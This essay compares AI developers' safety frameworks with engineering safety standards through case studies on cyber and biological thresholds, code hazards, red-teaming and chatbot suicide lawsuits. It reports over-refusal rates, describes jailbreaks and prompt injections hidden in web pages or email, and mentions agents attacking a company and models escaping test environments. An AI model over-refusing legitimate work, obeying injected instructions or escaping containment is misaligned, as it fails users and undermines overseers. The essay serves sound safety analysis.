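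Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay. One applies if it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The other applies if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. A model counts as highly capable only if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, for example if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. If a model could help design a new biological weapon but had not crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have to extend its safeguards but would not have to delay.

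In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. This gives the public less assurance than the old pledge, because the company can decide not to pause without breaking its word.

Engineers sometimes judge a new system against existing ones. European transport regulators use a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the current state of the art. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that AI developers use many different baselines, including human performance, their own previous models and their competitors' models. These baselines can shift with every release. If each new model were 10 percent riskier than the one before, the risk would be 2.6 times as high after ten releases, although developers could truthfully say that each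 release had added little risk.

Anthropic may still be right about what a single company should do. If a rival is about to release a similar model anyway, a pause might protect very few people. That is a reason to accept the risk, but it doesn't reduce the risk. Anthropic accepts this distinction and promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models pose as much. When a comparison with other companies' models plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the Risk Report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who choose some of the directors.

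### The frameworks beside the standards

| | Functional safety standards | The three frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | A protective function in particular equipment | A model and its safeguards, with some allowance for how widely the company releases it |
| Measure of risk | Probability of dangerous failure, derived from how much the function must reduce the risk | Level of ability, followed by a judgment of whether the safeguards are sufficient |
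| Who sets the limit | Regulators, standards committees, or a company that must justify its limit | The developer |
| Independence of the assessor | Greater for higher integrity levels, up to a separate organization | Mostly the developer's own staff and board, with outside review in some cases |
| Ordinary failures | The main subject | Left to other policies and to customers |

The most important difference between these frameworks and safety engineering is how they measure risk. The frameworks use capability thresholds, which Ziosi and colleagues in an Oxford-led project describe as a proxy for risk. American aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. None of the three AI companies publishes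 a comparable figure.

Without such a figure, it is hard to say how good a safeguard has to be. If a piece of aircraft equipment fails once in a million hours and the limit is once in a billion, engineers know they must make failures 1,000 times rarer. An AI company cannot use a capability threshold to choose between a filter that stops 99 percent of dangerous requests and a slower one that stops 99.9 percent. Ziosi and colleagues add that capability tests may not detect some harms, such as violations of fundamental rights. They offer no solutions of their own but cite proposals to tie thresholds to specific accident scenarios and numerical levels of risk.

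The independence of assessors also differs. Under IEC 61508, an independent colleague may assess a function at the lowest integrity level, but an independent organization should assess one at the highest. Google involves outside experts when it considers this appropriate. The governance section of its framework is a single paragraph, and a review of the latest version, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticizes the company for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

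Anthropic's outside reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with its staff. But Anthropic is required to hire one only when a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information, or when the Trust asks for a review. The reviewer then has 30 days to comment, and Anthropic can act without waiting for the comments.

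### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had reached that level. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level. Safety engineers would approve of the August announcement, because OpenAI took the possibility of danger seriously before it had proof.

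The designation meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards during development and for release. OpenAI had already said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was strengthening its monitoring and containment of models in training, partly because its own agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The company began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

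In November, OpenAI released a second model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers who do authorized security work, and rated it Critical too. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said that its researchers had used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, classified as high severity. OpenAI said the model had also helped them write working attacks on 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers.

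There is strong evidence that these models are good at finding flaws, but a safety engineer would still ask which system the rating describes. The same rating covers three cases that need different protection. During training, Astra runs on OpenAI's computers, where the main hazard is that it breaks out of its test environment. In the public product, a criminal might get past the filters. A security tester using GPT-6 Cyber might lose control of a working attack before anyone has fixed the flaw.

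OpenAI has moved toward this way of thinking. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate reviews for research, use by its own staff and release to the public. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on sealed-off computers and monitoring. As a model gains wider access, the company relies more on the model's alignment and on controls in the surrounding system.

The engineer would also want a list of losses. Suppose someone uses Astra to shut down a hospital's records for a day, and two patients die because doctors cannot look up their allergies. The deaths fall far below OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, but the hospital would put them on its list. The same flaw might let someone else shut down a country's power grid.

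The rating also does not measure how likely an attack is. Suppose people make 100,000 attempts a year to get criminal hacking help from the public version. If the filters stop 99.9 percent of them and one in a hundred of the rest leads to a damaging attack, there is one damaging attack a year. If the filters stop only 99 percent, there are ten, but Astra is rated Critical in both cases.

OpenAI's leaders accepted any remaining risk, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board. The official who accepts a risk under the American military standard is not fully independent either, but does work for the department that will use the equipment. Nobody at OpenAI represented the hospitals that run Linux in deciding whether to accept the risk.

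### Claude Opus 5.5 and biological weapons

Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 5.5, which it released in September 2026, had reached its CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not its CB-2 threshold. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon with the potential for catastrophe. It reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if it can replace a specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit from the few hundred in the world.

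At CB-1, Anthropic's policy requires filters that watch for dangerous requests, controls on who may bypass them, rewards for people who report ways around them, and measures against theft of the model. CB-2 would have required protections at least as strong over a wider range of topics, and advice to governments on how to detect such weapons early. For users, then, the finding mainly affected how much the filters had to cover.

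Anthropic revised the wording of its CB-2 threshold in May 2026, four months before it released Opus 5.5, to match the threat more closely. The new wording may well be better, but an outside assessor would want to know whether Opus 5.5 would also have stayed below the old threshold.

Mass poisoning is clearly a loss, but it is less clear which system is being assessed. Most people use Opus 5.5 with the filters on, but Anthropic exempts some trusted users from them, and a thief with a copy of the weights would have no filters. A safety engineer would want a separate assessment for each of these cases.

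Likelihood is harder still. For models at CB-1, Anthropic recommends that developers argue that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. How much risk this allows depends on how likely a catastrophe already was. Nobody knows the true figures, but suppose the chance of a biological attack that kills a million people is 1 in 1,000 each year, and a model raises it by a tenth. The added chance is 1 in 10,000 a year. An increase of a tenth may not sound significant, even though it amounts to an average of 100 more deaths a year.

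Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They normally inform the board and the Trust afterward.

### Risks that fall outside

Some harms have no threshold in any of these frameworks. Maynard (2026), in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, studies how companies come to leave out certain risks, which he calls orphan risks. He compares documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. (Anthropic's model Fable 5 helped with an earlier version of the paper, which Maynard then rewrote himself.)

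Persuasion is his main example. OpenAI's first framework, in December 2023, graded a model's ability to change people's beliefs on the same scale as its ability to help with weapons or hacking. In April 2025 the company removed the category because it did not fit the criteria for severe harm, and left persuasion to its usage policies and misuse investigations. Unlike the framework, these had no published thresholds.

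In May 2026 OpenAI brought back much of the persuasion category as "harmful manipulation" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The company therefore has one list of risks it chose itself and a longer one it publishes to satisfy regulators. Maynard thinks the category returned because regulators had begun to influence the list. He sees little evidence that persuasion had suddenly become more dangerous in the meantime.

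He argues that risks tend to stay in a company's framework if they are measurable, severe and auditable, and if addressing them does not put the company at a competitive disadvantage. The history of persuasion as a risk category shows that companies can add or remove a category for reasons other than the size of the danger. That history is weaker evidence about the role of competition, because public documents rarely reveal a company's motives. Google also includes manipulation in its framework, although it calls the threshold for that risk exploratory.

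An overdose is easy to measure and audit, but a single one is not severe enough to meet OpenAI's threshold. Suppose 11,000 hospitals use the dose tool from the earlier example, and each has one fatal overdose every eleven years. About 1,000 patients would die each year, and within a few years the total would reach the thousands that OpenAI counts as severe harm. A test for dangerous abilities would not detect this, because misplacing a decimal point is not an ability. UL 4600 advises adding up a vehicle's risks to catch this kind of problem.

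AI developers could reply that the tool's supplier and the medical regulators are responsible for it. That division of work is sensible, but it works only if the supplier can find out how often the model makes such errors.

### The developers' case

AI developers have good reasons to start with capability. No one has used a language model to cause a pandemic, so developers have no failure statistics to consult and cannot reasonably wait for any. A model also has many uses, so they cannot judge it in a single setting. But they can test its abilities before release.

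The lack of statistics is a problem for engineers too. Aviation rules allow one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which a single aircraft would need about 114,000 years to fly. Engineers estimate how often such rare events will happen from the failure rates of parts, tests and near misses. This works less well against criminals, who look for weak points and tell one another what they find, so one person who discovers how to get past a filter can make it useless overnight.

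Even so, AI companies can measure parts of the chain, such as how often people ask for forbidden help, how often testers get past the filters and how quickly staff notice. Google already considers past misuse attempts when it assesses the remaining risk. Publishing a range for each measurement and explaining the uncertainty would help a hospital plan its defenses more than the word "Critical" does.

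The argument that a model has no single use is strongest for models that outsiders can adapt freely, and weaker for a company's own products. OpenAI decides who may use GPT-6 Cyber and for what work, so it could describe the users, the hazards and the procedures for handling newly discovered flaws. Anthropic could do the same for the trusted users it exempts from its filters. Neither company would have to predict what every other customer might build.

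Capability tests are most useful when they find no dangerous capability. If a model cannot help design a pathogen, it cannot do so for a student, a terrorist or someone who has stolen the model, whatever the setting. Lacking the capability is better than filtering it for the same reason Guide 51 ranks removing a hazard above guarding against it. But Astra and Opus 5.5 both crossed a threshold. Once a model does, safety depends on filters, access rules, monitoring and people's responses to warnings, so the company has to analyze the whole system and not only the model.

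A reassuring result also depends on how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for doing this, though it thought a serious underestimate unlikely. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

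RBC-Ukraine, in *OpenAI Is Ready to Give Up Superintelligence if Humanity Cannot Control It* (2026), reported that OpenAI wanted all leading developers to prove their safeguards adequate before crossing each new capability threshold. The company warned that measures of a model's intelligence do not guarantee that people can control it. For the first threshold, it proposed that developers show they can monitor the model's behavior well enough, which depends on the monitors as well as the model.

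## A code-writing model judged by its hazards and by its refusals

OpenAI once analyzed Codex, one of its own models, much as engineers analyze an aircraft. Codex turned written instructions into computer code and worked inside GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. (OpenAI now uses the name for a coding agent that runs on far newer models.) *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced Codex, included a short hazard analysis that cited Leveson. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) set out the full method. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, did the work while at OpenAI.

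### From abilities to risks

Khlaaf and colleagues began by testing what Codex could do. This is an unusual first step, because engineers normally know roughly how a new machine works and fails before they look for its hazards, but nobody knew this about Codex. It could handle two or three related variables but did poorly with four or more, and it failed at programs that do several things at once. It could not turn the requirements for an aircraft into software.

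They then looked for hazards from six sources, which included the uses people make of the model, the design of the product, the law and the economy. The usual definitions of harm seemed too narrow to them, so they wrote four losses of their own:

- Direct harm, which includes physical and psychological injury, damage to property or the environment, and violations of human rights.
- Incitement, manipulation or radicalization, when the model's output is a significant cause of someone harming themselves or others.
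- Discriminatory harm to a group of people.
- Consequential error, when false information leads people or institutions into mistakes that make lives worse. A wrong answer about whom a celebrity is dating doesn't count.

One of their examples of direct harm, written before ChatGPT existed, was a model that encourages suicide in a therapy setting.

Khlaaf and colleagues rated each hazard by severity and likelihood. A single death counted as catastrophic, whereas OpenAI's present framework starts at thousands of deaths. "Critical" covered injuries that put several people in hospital, or serious errors that affected many. "Major" meant injury or serious error for a few people, and "minor" meant no lasting harm. The five levels of likelihood came from the American military standard, but the team often had no data and had to estimate a hazard's likelihood from the ability tests. The two ratings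 together determined what the company should do.

| | Frequent | Probable | Occasional | Remote | Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable after review |
| Critical | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable after review |
| Major | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review |
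| Minor | Acceptable after review | Acceptable after review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

"Unacceptable" meant that the company should stop operations and fix the problem immediately. "Undesirable" left the decision to senior management.

One hazard was that Codex tended to continue bad code with more bad code. A programmer might give Copilot a program with a subtle bug and get back further bugs that exposed customers' data. Khlaaf and colleagues treated this as a failure of alignment, since the programmer wanted code that worked. They rated the hazard's severity as critical and its likelihood as probable, which made the risk unacceptable. They expected tools that check code, extra training and clear documentation to reduce the likelihood to occasional, which would lower the risk to undesirable.

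The scales have some problems. The definition of "catastrophic" includes "direct harm", and one example of direct harm is abusive text that makes someone suffer, so read literally, the definition would make such a message catastrophic. For the hazard that Codex might help hostile groups build weapons, the proposed controls included a limit on how many requests a user could make. The controls lowered the severity rating from catastrophic to major but left the likelihood at improbable. Limiting requests should make such a weapon less likely, but it's hard to see why it would make the weapon less deadly.

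### What depended on the use

Khlaaf and colleagues defined their system as the online service through which customers sent requests to Codex, but they could not specify how customers would use the code. The same bug might freeze a game or stop a ventilator, so any single severity rating had to be a compromise.

They also declined to rank the possible controls, because the right order would depend on each system's costs and on what its model could do. They advised choosing controls by the British test of what is reasonably practicable. Because they considered it still an open question how much each control would reduce the risk, the lower rating for buggy code was a forecast. They recommended further evaluation in specific contexts of use.

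*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes upstream safety, which concerns a model before anyone has chosen a use for it, from downstream safety, which concerns a system in its context. The Codex analysis used a downstream method to assess upstream safety. It produced a good list of hazards, but its ratings would have been much firmer for one customer with one product.

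### Refusals, over-refusals and safe completions

Laboratories now publish a different kind of evidence for coding and chat models. Testers send a model requests that its developer forbids and count how often the reply is harmless. They also send harmless requests, often on sensitive subjects, and count how often the model mistakenly refuses, which is called over-refusal. The second test is necessary because a model that refused everything would score 100 percent on the first.

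Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, gives a harmless response rate of 98.76 percent for Claude Opus 4.1, up from 97.27 percent for Opus 4, which means that failures fell by more than half. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, scored 97.84 percent on a newer version of the test, against 99.27 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all of the gap came from one new category, illegal and controlled substances, in which Mythos Preview failed more than a quarter of the time. That failure rate would matter a great deal to a charity that works with drug users, but perhaps not to the developer of a homework app. Mythos Preview refused fewer harmless requests, about 6 in 10,000 compared with 71 for Opus 4.6.

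Improving one score can worsen the other. In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in cybersecurity-related coding tests, but also refused more harmless ones. In September, because Claude Fable 5.1 was better at hacking, Anthropic set the model's filters with a wider safety margin and warned that they would keep blocking some legitimate work.

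OpenAI's models had learned to either answer a request or refuse it, which works badly when the same question could come from a burglar or a locksmith. In 2025, OpenAI began to train for "safe completions", an approach that focuses on the reply more than on the apparent intent of the request. The model can answer in part or in general terms and leave out the dangerous detail. The Prompt Index's *GPT-5 System Card Unpacked* lists safe completions among the main safety themes of that year's flagship model.

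OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the safe completion rate as its main measure for harmful requests. A reply passes if neither its text nor the model's actions break the company's policies. OpenAI chose conversations that earlier models had handled badly, so the error rates are higher than in ordinary use. To check the model's own behavior, it ran these tests without the public product's filters. OpenAI reports that Astra gave fewer unsafe replies than its predecessors and refused fewer harmless requests.

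Judging the model's reply is closer to what a safety engineer would do than judging the user's request, because only the reply can contribute to an injury. But the developer's policy still determines which replies count as safe, and it does not list the losses that any particular customer could suffer.

### Insecure code for a pump

A hypothetical waterworks has a pump that can raise the pressure in a water main to 16 bar, but the main is built for only 10. An employee asks a coding model for a web page where operators can set the pressure. The model writes a neat program that works the first time, but the program accepts any number from any computer on the office network without a password.

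The loss is that the main bursts, floods a street and injures several people. The hazard, in Leveson's sense, is that the pump drives the pressure above 10 bar. An intruder could cause this, or a tired operator who types 80 instead of 8.0. The worst-case conditions might be a night when little water is flowing and nobody is watching.

The model's refusal score is perfect because the request was harmless and the model was right to answer it. The reply would also count as a safe completion, because no policy forbids a waterworks from running its pump. But the hazard remains, and on the scales that Khlaaf and colleagues used, injuries to several people are critical. If the engineers think a burst will happen occasionally, the risk is undesirable. A relief valve that opens at 9.5 bar works regardless of what the software does and might make a burst improbable. The risk would then be acceptable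 after review, with no change to the model or its code.

Insecure code of this kind is common enough to plan for. In CSET's *Cybersecurity Risks of AI Generated Code*, researchers at Georgetown University gave five models, all now outdated, prompts that were likely to lead to insecure code. Almost half of the snippets contained bugs, many of them serious. Newer models may do much better, but their mistakes still follow patterns. In *Unreliable in Practice* (2026), Nogueira, Vieira and Campos of the University of Coimbra examined 86,726 code samples from seven models in four programming languages and found that the errors were systematic and varied with the model and the language. An engineer can test for a predictable fault more easily than for a random one, but 20 waterworks with the same model might all get the same flaw.

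A code-checking tool might detect the missing password, but it can't detect that the main bursts above 10 bar, because that number isn't in the program. One long-term proposal from Khlaaf and colleagues was to train models to ask about unclear parts of a request. That would help more here than any refusal, because the waterworks needed to be asked what the highest safe pressure was.

### A refused chemistry question

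The reverse also happens. A teacher preparing a lesson asks a model why ammonium nitrate, a common fertilizer, can explode. The model refuses because the question resembles one a bomb-maker might ask. The refusal prevents no loss, because the explanation is in school textbooks and the teacher has no fertilizer.

Testers count the refusal as a success if they put the question on the forbidden list, and as an over-refusal if they put it on the harmless list. Neither score measures whether anyone was in danger.

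Suppose the person asking manages a warehouse with 200 tons of the fertilizer stacked beside fuel. The same refusal leaves a serious hazard in place, because the answer would have included advice to store the two apart. A safe completion would serve both people, since it could explain the chemistry and the storage rules without describing how to build a bomb. This is a good argument for OpenAI's change of method.

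### Red-teaming

Much of the evidence about refusals comes from red-teaming, a term taken from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy. In computer security it means attacking an organization's defenses as a real intruder would. AI companies mostly use it for attempts to make a model do something its developer forbids. The attackers may be people or other models.

OpenAI tests Astra with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Some attacks are jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Half of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks came from an attacker it had not used in training, to test whether Astra could resist unfamiliar attacks. Other attacks are prompt injections, which hide instructions in a web page or email that the model reads while working for someone else. Astra resisted 99.79 percent of these attacks, up from 96.23 percent,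 so successful attacks became about 18 times rarer.

An attacker who keeps trying can still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 0.21 percent chance of success, someone who made 500 attempts would have about a two in three chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI accounts for this in another test, which the model passes only if it resists every attempt the attacker is allowed.

A red team that tries to get past the model's refusals would not find the fault in the pump program, because the employee's request was innocent. A red team in the older sense, hired by the waterworks, would try to reach the pump from the office network and would probably find the fault. Both exercises have the same name, so a buyer who hears that "the AI has been red-teamed" should ask which one took place.

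### "AI safety is not a model property"

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turned this kind of objection into a general argument. *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil (now AI as Normal Technology), argues that a question about AI safety usually has no answer until someone specifies the context.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a deadline is near and that the details are attached. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never sees. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing any emails. They make a similar point about biological weapons. The hard steps are obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the result,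 and most of the questions along the way are ordinary biology. They add that a propagandist can ask for accurate news summaries and supply the misleading context later.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defenses should be placed where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners, for example, catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. They also want developers to measure marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what people could already do with other tools. They think it is pointless for red-teamers to ask whether someone can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. They would have testers look for new abilities that attackers are about to gain, so that others can prepare. They want outsiders to lead this work because they suspect a developer would rather not discover a danger it cannot prevent. OpenAI's announcement that Astra had reached its Critical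 level is some evidence against that suspicion.

The essay is mostly about misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents, and that studying models makes sense when people rely on flawed medical or legal advice. They also allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce because they are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

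Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Unsafe at any AUC* that a model's scores for safety, fairness and alignment are properties of a component. In their view, responsible design requires these properties, but they cannot establish safety by themselves. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem had already worked well in a military tanker. But conditions in the airliner were different, Boeing did not tell pilots about key differences, and fatal accidents followed.

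The laboratories' own results also show that context matters. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that the same model, Claude Opus 5, handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the company adds standing safety instructions, than when customers reached it directly without those instructions.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they previously paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They now want more spending on control, which means limiting and monitoring what AI agents can do, and expect it to achieve more than the same spending on alignment.

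In October 2026 they wrote in AI as Normal Technology that AI amplifies existing risks. They object to treating its effect on biological risk as an alignment problem and point instead to neglected public defenses. A 2019 report put the cost of adequate pandemic preparation at one or two dollars per person per year in most countries, and governments did not fund it even after COVID-19. In 2024 they had likewise advised putting defenses outside the model.

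### When the model is the right place

Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Detailed weapons advice is the strongest case for a safeguard in the model. Complete instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous in nearly every setting, and very few people who ask a chatbot for them have a legitimate reason. A refusal inconveniences those few but may prevent many deaths.

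How much risk a refusal removes depends on what else the attacker needs. Suppose someone planning an attack has 200 questions, of which 195 are ordinary biology and five are plainly about weapons. Refusing the five achieves little if the answers are easy to find elsewhere. If they are not, the refusals could stop the whole plan, even though the model answered the other 195 questions. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor said that information on how to create pathogens was readily available online. That argument is weaker now that Anthropic has concluded that Claude Opus 5.5 can significantly help people who have basic training make known weapons.

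Developers have also begun to supply some of the missing context. OpenAI says that Astra can become more cautious with users the company has flagged as high-risk, and that another safeguard combines warning signs from several conversations. An agent that builds a fake bank website and then writes the email linking to it has information about both parts of the fraud, unlike the chatbot in the 2024 essay. But a criminal can still build the website by hand and ask the model only for a polite email about an urgent deadline.

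## Deaths linked to chatbot conversations

Three years after Khlaaf and colleagues imagined a model that encourages suicide, Matthew and Maria Raine of California sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. No ruling reported by December 2026 had decided whether ChatGPT caused his death.

### What the Raines allege and what OpenAI answers

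The Raines filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they claim wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company pay for a defective product even if it took care. They also allege that OpenAI blocks users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same in conversations about self-harm.

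Adam Raine's parents say that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (Edelson PC and Tech Justice Law Project) alleges that OpenAI's own monitoring flagged 377 messages in his chats for self-harm and that nobody stepped in. The parents' lawyers also said they would prove that the company had rushed its chatbot to market (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*).

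OpenAI denies responsibility. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes its answer, in which the company blames any harm ChatGPT may have caused on Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of it. OpenAI also said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts for years and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

Both sides could be right about the numbers, because software can flag hundreds of messages and suggest a helpline a hundred times without any person learning that a boy is in danger.

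In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped the Raines' case with eleven others and paused them all until a trial judge took over. OpenAI had supported grouping the cases, and the Raines had opposed it. In July, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more suits, and Swift wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) that the litigation could last for years. By 1 December, the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

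The families' case depends largely on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, and if the court agrees, the families will probably have to prove that the company was careless. If it is a product, they can argue that its design was defective even if OpenAI was careful, which is closer to how a safety engineer would approach the question. In a 2025 case against another chatbot company, Character Technologies, a court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

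### A loss outside the framework

Any safety engineer would list death as a loss. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) counts death and severe psychological injury among the core harms of traditional safety science, and treats milder effects on mental wellbeing as a later extension of the word "safety". Adam Raine's death counts as a safety matter even under the traditional meaning.

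OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, whose second version came out in the month he died, tracked dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks rather than deaths like his. OpenAI addressed self-harm in its usage policies and in tests of whether its models refuse forbidden requests, but no level in the framework could have blocked a model's release because it handled suicidal users badly.

An engineer would also read the company's word "misuse" differently, because under Guide 51 designers are supposed to plan for misuse they can predict. OpenAI's terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbade anyone to use ChatGPT for self-harm. But designers can easily predict that some teenagers will ignore the terms and confide in a chatbot that answers kindly at any hour. Terms of use are the weakest kind of protection in Guide 51's ranking.

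### Why long conversations are different

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post titled "Helping people when they need it most" that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. A model might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks the company's rules.

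One likely reason is that a model bases each reply on the conversation so far. After 300 messages of despair and sympathy, it is more likely to produce more of the same, and its safety training may have included few conversations that long.

Suppose a model answers badly one time in 100 during the first 200 messages about suicide, and one time in ten after that. It would score 99 percent on a test made up of single messages. Someone who writes 300 messages would get about 12 bad replies, ten of them in the last hundred. People who write that many messages about suicide probably include many of those in the most danger.

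In their November 2025 petition to group the suits, plaintiffs' lawyers blame features that keep people talking, including human mannerisms, constant availability, a tendency to agree with the user, and a memory that stores intimate details. That memory can carry a mood or a false belief from one chat into the next, which a tester who starts every conversation with an empty memory would miss.

### What OpenAI changed and what it counted

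In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls that let a parent link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and switch off its memory. If the system detects signs of acute distress, trained staff review the case and may alert the parent, so the safeguards include people as well as the model's replies.

In October OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of crisis, along with test results for an updated version of GPT-5, then its main model. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts.

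| What OpenAI reported | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% a week | People, judged by what they typed |
| Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% a week | People, judged by what they typed |
| Users with signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% a week | People, judged by what they typed |
| Acceptable replies in difficult conversations about suicide | 91%, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5 | Replies, graded by software against OpenAI's rules |
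| Unwanted replies in such conversations, compared with the older GPT-4o | 52% fewer | Replies, judged by clinicians |
| Reliability in long conversations | Over 95% | Performance in tests that OpenAI designed to be difficult |

The encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, which cites the magazine Wired, puts the first figure at 1.2 million people a week, which implies about 800 million users. In Guide 51's terms, the estimate gives some indication of exposure, or how often vulnerable people use the chatbot, but not of how many of them it hurt or helped.

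The tests measured replies, and the share judged unacceptable in difficult conversations about suicide fell from 23 percent to 9 percent, a large improvement if the graders are right. But the clinicians who judged replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so the standard is uncertain. Multiplying 9 percent by 1.2 million people would also be wrong, because OpenAI chose test conversations that models tend to handle badly.

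The result for long conversations is harder to interpret, because those tests probably differ too much from the tests of other conversations about suicide to compare the two. GPT-5 scored better in the long conversations, the reverse of the problem OpenAI had described in August. It would be more useful to report the failure rate at the 10th, 100th and 300th message of the same conversations.

None of these figures counts deaths, suicide attempts or hospital admissions. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to the standard tests for later models, but those tests also grade the models' replies. To count harm, researchers would have to learn what happened to users after they closed the app, which would require users' consent or access to medical records.

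### The hazard and its controls

The loss in these cases is a user's death. The hazard, in Leveson's sense, is that a person in crisis stays in a long conversation with a chatbot while nobody who could help knows about it. The worst-case conditions are that the person is young, alone and awake at night. The hazard exists even if every reply is kind and sensible, though a bad reply makes matters worse.

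The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, describe almost exactly this situation in a suit they filed in October 2026. They allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life at about 2:10 one morning in March, and that it did not alert them or the authorities. He died 23 days later. His mother said she "was asleep in the same house", according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

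A safety engineer would start by changing ChatGPT's design. OpenAI could stop it from acting as a confidant for children, clear its memory of dark conversations, or have it suggest a break long before the 300th message. The engineer would then add guards outside the model, such as a separate program that tracks a user's risk over weeks and refers serious cases to a trained counselor. A helpline number on the screen would come last, because the person in crisis has to decide to use it.

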